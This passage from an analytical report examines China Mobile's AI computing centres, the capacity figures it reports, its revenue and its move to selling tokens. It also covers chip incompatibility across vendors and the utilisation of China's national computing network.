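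Reporting load more often helps, but it adds traffic, and Yao and colleagues warn that very frequent updates can also make paths switch back and forth. They require CATS systems to show when a load figure has expired, to keep working when reports are late, and to avoid this switching. Li and colleagues suggest damping the updates or sending one only when the load crosses a threshold. They also point out that an attacker could flood the network with updates by rapidly starting and deleting copies of a service.

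A central selector has an advantage here because it can count the requests it has already sent to each site, while separate routers have no record of where the others have just sent requests.

### Programs written for one maker's chips

The Shanghai company's job has a more basic problem if its program was written for Nvidia chips and the idle chips in Guizhou are made by Huawei. Programs for Nvidia chips usually rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which turns code into instructions for Nvidia hardware. Huawei's Ascend chips use different instructions and a separate platform, CANN.

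How much work it takes to move a program to another make of chip depends on how the program was written. If its developers used a common framework such as PyTorch, which has versions for several makes of chip, they may have to change very little. Routines written by hand to run faster on Nvidia's chips are harder to move, and the developers then have to check that the results are still right and the speed is acceptable. A week of rewriting would take many times longer than the 7.6 hours that choosing Guizhou would have saved the company.

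The scheduler has to treat the country's AI chips as several pools because some jobs can run only on certain chips. Idle Ascend chips, for example, can't shorten a queue of jobs that need Nvidia chips.

China Mobile has been developing software to let applications move between different makers' chips. In *Addressing Challenges of Cross-Architecture Dynamic Migration Over Heterogeneous Acceleration System*, a conference talk for the company, Chen (2024) called dependence on one vendor's tools a key problem. Chen proposed describing all accelerators in a common form and adding an intermediate compiler that uses the makers' existing compilers to produce code for each chip. By April 2025 China Mobile was claiming that developers could write an application once and move it among seven vendors' chips with one click.

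It also claimed to have trained models on a mixture of five vendors' chips with a "speedup ratio" of 94.5%, which presumably means that the mixed cluster reached 94.5% of the combined speed of its parts. Training on mixed chips is difficult because the fast ones sit idle until the slow ones finish, unless the software gives the fast ones more of the work. China Electronics News doesn't say which models the company trained or how many chips it used, so it is hard to tell whether ordinary customers' programs would run as efficiently.

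Standards for pooling are meant to let one piece of software manage chips from different makers and owners. A national committee on data standards, TC609, had released nine technical documents by June 2026, and Zhang Xianghong, who heads its working group on data infrastructure, said they largely established the framework for computing networks. Such standards can let a platform find, reserve and bill for an Ascend chip in the same way as an Nvidia one, but they can't make a CUDA program run on the Ascend chip.

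### The computing market in Wuhu

Wuhu, a city in Anhui, has one of the two data-centre clusters in the Yangtze River Delta hub. It also has a public marketplace where customers can buy computing, data and AI models much as they would shop online. A city-owned company runs the marketplace from an exhibition building called the Computing Cube (算立方). In August 2026 the marketplace offered more than 1,100 computing products, according to Anhui Daily's *“算立方”里奔涌海量数据* (2026).

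Xinhua's *芜湖有“数”* (2026) reported that Wuhu had more than 71,400 PFLOPS of intelligent computing by November 2026, about 70% of Anhui province's total. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom supply over half of the city's capacity. But Huawei's cloud business and Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, have also set up there, and much of their capacity presumably serves their own customers.

Trade on the marketplace looks small next to that total. Wuhu gives companies vouchers that cover up to half the cost of computing. By August 2026 it had issued more than 40 million yuan of them, which Anhui Daily credits with bringing about nearly 400 million yuan of computing sales. At the 18 yuan an hour that 九章云极 charges for 312 TFLOPS, 400 million yuan buys about 790 PFLOPS for a year, or roughly 1% of what the city has installed. At a third of that price, it would buy about 3%. This is a rough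 guide at best, because it leaves out sales made without vouchers. The vouchers covered only about a tenth of the spending they supported, and some of those customers would surely have bought computing anyway.

The known users are mostly young technology companies. The Computing Cube houses 31 of them rent-free, including the maker of an AI collar meant to translate human speech into pet noises. Robotics firms told Anhui Daily that computing power was their biggest bottleneck because training robots takes so much of it.

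Hu Rong, who chairs the company behind the marketplace, said in The Paper's *算力需求激增 芜湖算立方：上线算力产品1100余款* (2026) that it had mainly sold Nvidia computing in 2025 because Nvidia's software was the most complete. In 2026 many customers began to order chips from Huawei and Alibaba's T-Head in quantity. Many buyers will evidently accept incompatibility, though the shift may be due as much to a shortage of Nvidia chips in China as to better Chinese software.

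China Mobile is building its own data centre in Wuhu, and one of its official tasks is to schedule computing across regions. 智东西's *探访芜湖数据中心* (2026) describes a building there with 1,468 racks, where a leading internet company has moved in and customers fill more than 88% of the space. A tenant's servers normally run the tenant's own jobs, so China Mobile can't send the Shanghai company's job to them just because they are idle.

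### Seeing capacity and scheduling it

The national figures mostly measure how much computing the authorities can monitor. Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen runs a test platform that displays the load on data centres around the country. By June 2026 it covered 1.37 million PFLOPS (1,370 EFLOPS) of intelligent computing, about 72% of the national total according to the People's Daily article. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) gives the total at the end of June as 2,185 EFLOPS, which would make the share 63%. The 72% was probably calculated from an earlier, smaller total.

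Deng Qing, a director at the laboratory, calls monitoring the "eyes" of the network and a prerequisite for scheduling. Monitoring is much easier than scheduling, since the owner of a data centre only has to share its load figures. To schedule work there, a platform also needs the owner's agreement to take outside jobs, a price, a good enough network connection and chips that can run the program.

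The authorities are also connecting regions. By September 2026 they had approved 17 regional nodes for interconnecting computing, though an approved node isn't necessarily handling jobs yet. Ten provincial-level regions had linked their platforms to a national one in August 2025 (Zhu, 2025, *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*). A year later six central provinces joined what officials call the national integrated computing network. Henan and Shanxi are on both lists, so these are presumably separate systems. The state has not yet settled on a single place to connect, and Wuhu alone has links to four national platforms.

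In spring 2025, China Mobile announced that its network had connected 21 AI centres and three national supercomputing centres, and that it could schedule a sixth of the country's computing. This headline figure also measures how much computing the Brain can reach, not how much work it has moved.

None of these figures gives the share of jobs that move between sites or owners. Measuring that share in chip-hours would be most useful, because a million short requests can take less computing than one training run. The measure would also have to exclude jobs that China Mobile moves between its own buildings, because any large cloud company does this every day.

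## The AI computing centres and China Mobile's part in the national build-out

China Mobile's two best-documented AI computing centres are at Hohhot, in the Inner Mongolia hub, and at Harbin in the north-east, outside all eight hubs.

### Hohhot and Harbin

The Hohhot centre has nearly 20,000 AI accelerators with a total rating of 6.7 EFLOPS at FP16, according to China Mobile's sustainability report for 2025. Harbin has 18,000 accelerators and 6.93 EFLOPS, all from Chinese-made chips. The company says that, among telecoms operators worldwide, Hohhot is the largest liquid-cooled centre of its kind and Harbin is the largest single cluster. Some of the big cloud and AI companies, which this comparison excludes, have far larger clusters.

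A centre at Jiashan, near Shanghai, may have overtaken both sites as China Mobile's largest. 司库财经 (2026), in the business column *AI时代的铺路人，中国移动的算力使命*, reports that it opened in June 2026 after a first investment of 5 billion yuan. It can hold a cluster of 50,000 accelerators, though the number installed may be lower.

Dividing each centre's capacity by its number of chips gives about 335 TFLOPS per chip at Hohhot and 385 at Harbin. China Mobile's report doesn't name the chip models, so any identification is an inference. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, is rated at 312 TFLOPS and its successor, the H100, at about 990, so both centres seem to use chips roughly as fast as the A100. Huawei's Ascend 910B would fit, since its versions range from about 280 to 400 TFLOPS. Harbin's average is too low for a site with many of Huawei's newer 910C chips, which reach nearly 800. Hohhot could have a mixture of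 chips, and China Mobile claims fully domestic computing only for Harbin.

Harbin's nominal capacity equals that of about 7,000 H100s, which is enough to train a substantial model. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so a model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time and learns from 15 trillion tokens needs 4.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Harbin could finish them in about 19 days if its chips averaged 40% of their rated speed. Chip failures often interrupt runs of that length. China Mobile claims its software has kept models with hundreds of billions of parameters training stably for more than 30 days.

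The company also has 12 regional training centres, and its sites range in size from 100 accelerators to more than 10,000. It trains its own Jiutian models at these sites and rents them to customers, who can train a model from scratch or adapt an existing one to their industry. By July 2026 it also had 1,500 smaller edge sites, according to The Star's *China Mobile unveils massive AI infrastructure push* (2026).

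China Mobile is putting more emphasis on inference, the work of running a finished model for its users. Its general manager, Chen Yangfan, said in September 2026 that the company was speeding up work on inference clusters and planning a distributed network for them (TMTPost's *中国移动总经理陈扬帆：适度超前建强算力基础设施，AIDC总签约规模超7GW* (2026)). Inference suits a company with many scattered sites much better than training does, because each site can run its own copy of a model and answer requests without exchanging gradients with the others.

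### Self-built and rented capacity

China Mobile's reported capacity nearly tripled in the second half of 2025, but much of the increase probably came from a change in what the company counted.

| Date | Intelligent computing (EFLOPS, FP16) | Machines included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End of 2024 | 29.2 | Self-built |
| Mid-2025 | 33.3 | Unstated, probably self-built |
| End of 2025 | 92.5 | Self-built and rented |
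| Mid-2026 | 112.7 | Self-built and rented |

The first figure comes from China Mobile's sustainability report for 2024, which explicitly limits it to self-built capacity. TelecomLead's *China Mobile H1 2025 results* (2025) gives the second without a definition, but the two figures are close enough to suggest the same measure. China Mobile's *Annual Report 2025* introduces the wider total, which includes rented computing, according to a footnote. The table of operating data gives no 2024 figure for this total, so shareholders can't calculate like-for-like growth.

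If self-built capacity was still near 33 EFLOPS at the end of 2025, China Mobile was renting nearly two-thirds of its 92.5 EFLOPS total. The rented share may be lower, because the company could have finished several centres in the preceding six months. Hohhot and Harbin together account for only 15% of the total.

Renting is a sensible way to meet demand quickly, and customers may not care who owns the chips. But rented machines don't add to the country's total, and China Mobile can lose access to them when a lease ends.

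The target for 2026 is also ambiguous. Quartr's *China Mobile (941) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) lists "over 48,000 PFLOPS" (48 EFLOPS) right after targets for net customer additions. If this is a target for total self-built capacity, it is 44% above the 33.3 EFLOPS of mid-2025. If it is an addition to the wider total, that total should reach about 140 EFLOPS by the end of 2026. The company added 20.2 EFLOPS in the first half, so it would have to add capacity faster in the second.

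The column by 司库财经 gives capacity as 73.8 EFLOPS in October 2026, following an earlier figure of 29.2 EFLOPS for self-built capacity. That would favour the second reading, since China Mobile would otherwise have beaten its target by half. But the column is a weak source. Its estimate that China Mobile has a tenth of the country's computing power comes from dividing the October figure by a national total that seems to be more than a year old.

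### What the centres earn

China Mobile earned 52.9 billion yuan from computing services in the first half of 2026, up 14%. Most of this is ordinary cloud and data-centre business, including online storage for consumers. Intelligent computing brought in 5.3 billion yuan, 130% more than a year earlier but only about 1.2% of revenue from the company's principal businesses, which exclude handset sales.

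The company also reported that revenue from AI data centres, where it mainly provides buildings and power for AI machines, rose by 486%, but it gave no amount. Revenue from all its data centres rose by about 2.2 billion yuan, so unless revenue from the ordinary ones fell, the AI centres earned at most about 2.7 billion yuan.

China Mobile reports "AI services" separately, at 49.3 billion yuan, up 0.9%. This category includes online shopping and a video and music business, so it is a poor measure of demand for AI.

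Profit fell 6.3% to 78.9 billion yuan. *中国移动上半年营运收入同比下降1.1%，算力业务成增长引擎，AIDC收入大增486%* (张, 2026) lists a tax change among the causes. In January 2026 the state raised value-added tax on mobile data, text messages and broadband from 6% to 9%. If customer prices stay the same, the increase cuts the operator's revenue by about 2.8%. Communications revenue fell by 5.7%, so it would have declined even without the tax change. The fall was about 21 billion yuan, while computing services added 6.5 billion.

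China Mobile's net profit fell 12.2% in the third quarter, but its *2026年第三季度报告* (2026) shows almost no change once one-off items, mainly losses on financial assets, are excluded.

China Mobile's spending is shifting towards computing faster than its revenue is. In the first half of 2026 it invested 15.6 billion yuan in computing networks, 6.5 billion more than a year earlier, and cut investment in communications networks by 4.1 billion, according to TMTPost's *中国移动上半年资本开支610亿元，算力投入大幅加码、通信网投入收缩* (2026). Computing still made up only about a quarter of the 61 billion yuan total.

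Caixin's *中国移动：2027年算力投资1000亿元 投入7个吉瓦级数据中心* (2026) reports that China Mobile plans to invest 100 billion yuan in computing in 2027 and to complete seven gigawatt-scale data centres that year. The investment would be more than three times the rate of early 2026 and nearly three-quarters of the company's entire capital budget for 2026. The chairman, Chen Zhongyue, expects computing capacity to double in each of the next two years, which would take it from the mid-2026 total to about 450 EFLOPS.

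### From renting chips to selling tokens

China Mobile has traditionally rented out space in its data centres or time on its machines. It now also wants to sell tokens. The customer sends a request to a model and pays for the tokens the model processes, without renting any chips.

The company has set up a Token Office to run this business and calls the centres behind it a "token factory". Its platform, MoMA (Mixture of Models and Agents), gives customers access to many models through one connection and can choose a model for each request, such as a small, cheap one for a simple question or a larger one for a difficult question. MoMA has its own pool of computers, and China Mobile was running pilots in several regions by August 2026.

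Selling tokens avoids much of the incompatibility between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips. China Mobile adapts each model to its chips once, and its customers don't need to know which chips produced the answer. This should make domestic chips easier to sell.

Selling tokens instead of renting out chips by the hour also moves the risk of idle machines from the customer to the operator. Generating a token takes about two calculations per parameter in use, so a model using 50 billion parameters needs 100 billion calculations per token. A 312-TFLOPS chip running at 20% of its rated speed can produce about 2.2 million tokens an hour. At 18 yuan an hour, the price 九章云极 charges for that much computing, the chip costs 8 yuan per million tokens. If requests keep the chip busy only half the time, the cost doubles to 16 yuan, and the operator has to absorb the increase.

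Better software has the opposite effect. China Mobile claims that its inference software has quadrupled the output of a single machine. If the gain holds for ordinary workloads, the cost per token would fall by three-quarters. But competitors are making similar improvements, and prices may fall just as fast.

As a unit of sale, a token is more like a kilowatt-hour than an hour of chip time is, because the customer pays for output. But tokens don't give the industry a common unit, because one from a small model can be worth far less than one from a large model. The chairman's statement for the first half of 2026 describes the token strategy at length but doesn't give sales volume or revenue.

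### A twentieth of the national total

China Mobile's 112.7 EFLOPS is about 5% of the national total, which China Daily reported as 2,185 EFLOPS in mid-2026, up 177% in a year. The comparison is valid only if both totals use FP16 and count rented machines the same way. If the national figure assigns each machine to its owner, China Mobile's share is smaller.

China Mobile's share of the country's AI computing has probably been falling. If the national total grew evenly over the year, it rose by about 66% in the first half of 2026, compared with 22% for China Mobile. Some of the national increase may come from better monitoring of existing machines, but the gap is wide. China Mobile is a large participant in the build-out, but other organisations hold most of the country's AI computing.

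The industry ministry's new five-year plan sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS for 2030. Reaching it from the mid-2026 level would require growth of about 40% a year, far below the recent rate. The plan also projects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment by 2030 in information infrastructure, including mobile and fibre networks.

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that China was preparing a separate plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on AI data centres over five years. According to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, the National Development and Reform Commission is drafting the plan, and China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the sites. At least 80% of the technology, including AI chips, would come from domestic suppliers. The money would come mainly from very long-term government bonds and state investment funds, with some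 from bank loans and private capital, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*.

Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already given the 2 trillion yuan figure in January 2025, as a projection of the total investment new guidelines would bring about. The figure is also small by American standards, at about $60 billion a year, compared with the $760 billion Trivium China expects the largest US cloud companies to invest in 2026. Bloomberg's account adds the two operators' role and the 80% requirement, but both come from unnamed sources describing a draft.

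An average of 400 billion yuan a year is nearly three times China Mobile's whole capital budget for 2026, so the company could pay for only a small part from its own funds.

The supply of domestic chips may limit the build-out more than money does. In October 2025 China Mobile set a target of more than 100 EFLOPS of fully domestic computing by the end of 2028, and planned to explore a cluster of 100,000 accelerators (Huanqiu's *中国移动发布“AI+”行动计划升级暨“AI+”生态联盟* (2025)). The current total of 112.7 EFLOPS doesn't meet this target because it isn't limited to domestic chips. At Harbin's average of 385 TFLOPS per accelerator, 100 EFLOPS would take about 260,000 accelerators, more than fourteen times as many as Harbin has. Newer chips would reduce that number if Chinese factories can make enough of them.

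China Mobile is trying to help Chinese chipmakers in other ways. It has released OISA, a circuit design they can build into their products to connect accelerators directly to one another. Such fast links are one of Nvidia's main advantages in large clusters. Chen Yangfan also said China Mobile would make more strategic investments in AI and chip firms.

### How the state steers the company

The state controls China Mobile most directly through ownership, and its stake was still 68.67% in June 2026, according to China Mobile's *Interim Report 2026* (2026). Senior staff also move between the government and the company. Cheng Jianjun, who became a vice-president in February 2025 and oversees technological innovation, previously headed the industry ministry's radio bureau.

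China Mobile turns the broad instructions in national plans into targets of its own. It set its October 2025 targets, for example, in response to the State Council's call to spread AI through the economy. In September 2026 a vice-minister, Yu Xiaohui, urged the telecoms industry to expand computing capacity and to make its networks "moderately advanced", as China Daily's *AI-powered computing, connectivity in focus* (2026) reported. The phrase is official language for building somewhat ahead of demand, and Chen Yangfan had used it for China Mobile's computing plans eleven days earlier.

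The regulator that oversees central state-owned companies also named China Mobile's computing network one of those companies' ten "mega-projects" in 2025, and in July 2026 it unveiled an open-source AI platform that China Mobile leads. Managers can see from such recognition which work their owner values, even though it isn't an order to build.

The state also wants income from the company. China Mobile paid about 102 billion yuan in dividends in the first nine months of 2026, almost as much as the 103 billion it spent on fixed assets and similar items, according to figures in *中国移动前三季度净利同比降7.9%，云算力等其他业务收入增长近10%* (李, 2026). More than two-thirds of the dividends went to the state parent. China Mobile expects to pay out a stable or rising share of its profit in 2026, whereas a private company with the same policy mandate might have cut its dividend to build faster.

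### Idle data centres and the 90% figure

In July 2025 Reuters reported that many Chinese data centres were running at 20 to 30% of capacity, after local governments backed more projects than they could fill. It also reported that the industry ministry was working with China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom on a network to sell the unused capacity.

A year later, China Mobile reported a utilisation rate of over 90% for its "in-service resources". At the results briefing that August, it said demand for computing exceeded supply.

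These figures can all be right, because they cover different machines at different times. The 2025 reports covered data centres across the country, many of them small local projects. China Mobile's figure covers only its own resources in service, which excludes machines awaiting installation and presumably any it has switched off. In its report for 2025, China Mobile said it was reusing "long-idle servers" and powering off inefficient cabinets more promptly. These are good management practices that also raise the utilisation rate of the equipment still in service.

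The figure also depends on what "use" means, which China Mobile does not define. It could refer to chips that are rented or chips that are actively working. Suppose a centre has 1,000 accelerators, of which 800 are in service and 740 are rented. Its in-service rate is 92.5%. If customers' programs keep the rented chips busy half the time, an average of 370 are working at any moment, or 37% of the total.

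Revenue provides a rough check on the 90% figure. China Mobile had an average of about 103 EFLOPS in the first half of 2026. Selling all of it at 九章云极's price would have brought in nearly 26 billion yuan, about five times what China Mobile earned from intelligent computing. If paying customers were using 90% of it, they paid only about 4 yuan for what 九章云极 sells at 18. Large customers on long contracts get big discounts, and China Mobile earns no outside revenue when it trains its own models. Low revenue therefore doesn't disprove the 90% figure, but it suggests that paying customers were using much less than that or paying very little.

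The claim of excess demand is easier to believe, even though it helps the company justify its spending. Intelligent computing revenue more than doubled in a year, and robotics firms in Wuhu describe computing as their main bottleneck. But modern chips in large, well-connected clusters can be scarce while older machines in small centres sit idle. Selling that idle capacity through a national network would help where the machines can run the waiting jobs, but it can't make a few hundred old accelerators in a remote county part of a training cluster.

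Officials evidently still see utilisation as a problem. At a conference in September 2026, the industry ministry's chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, listed improving it among the next steps, and CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, said that policy attention had moved from building facilities to whether businesses could use them.
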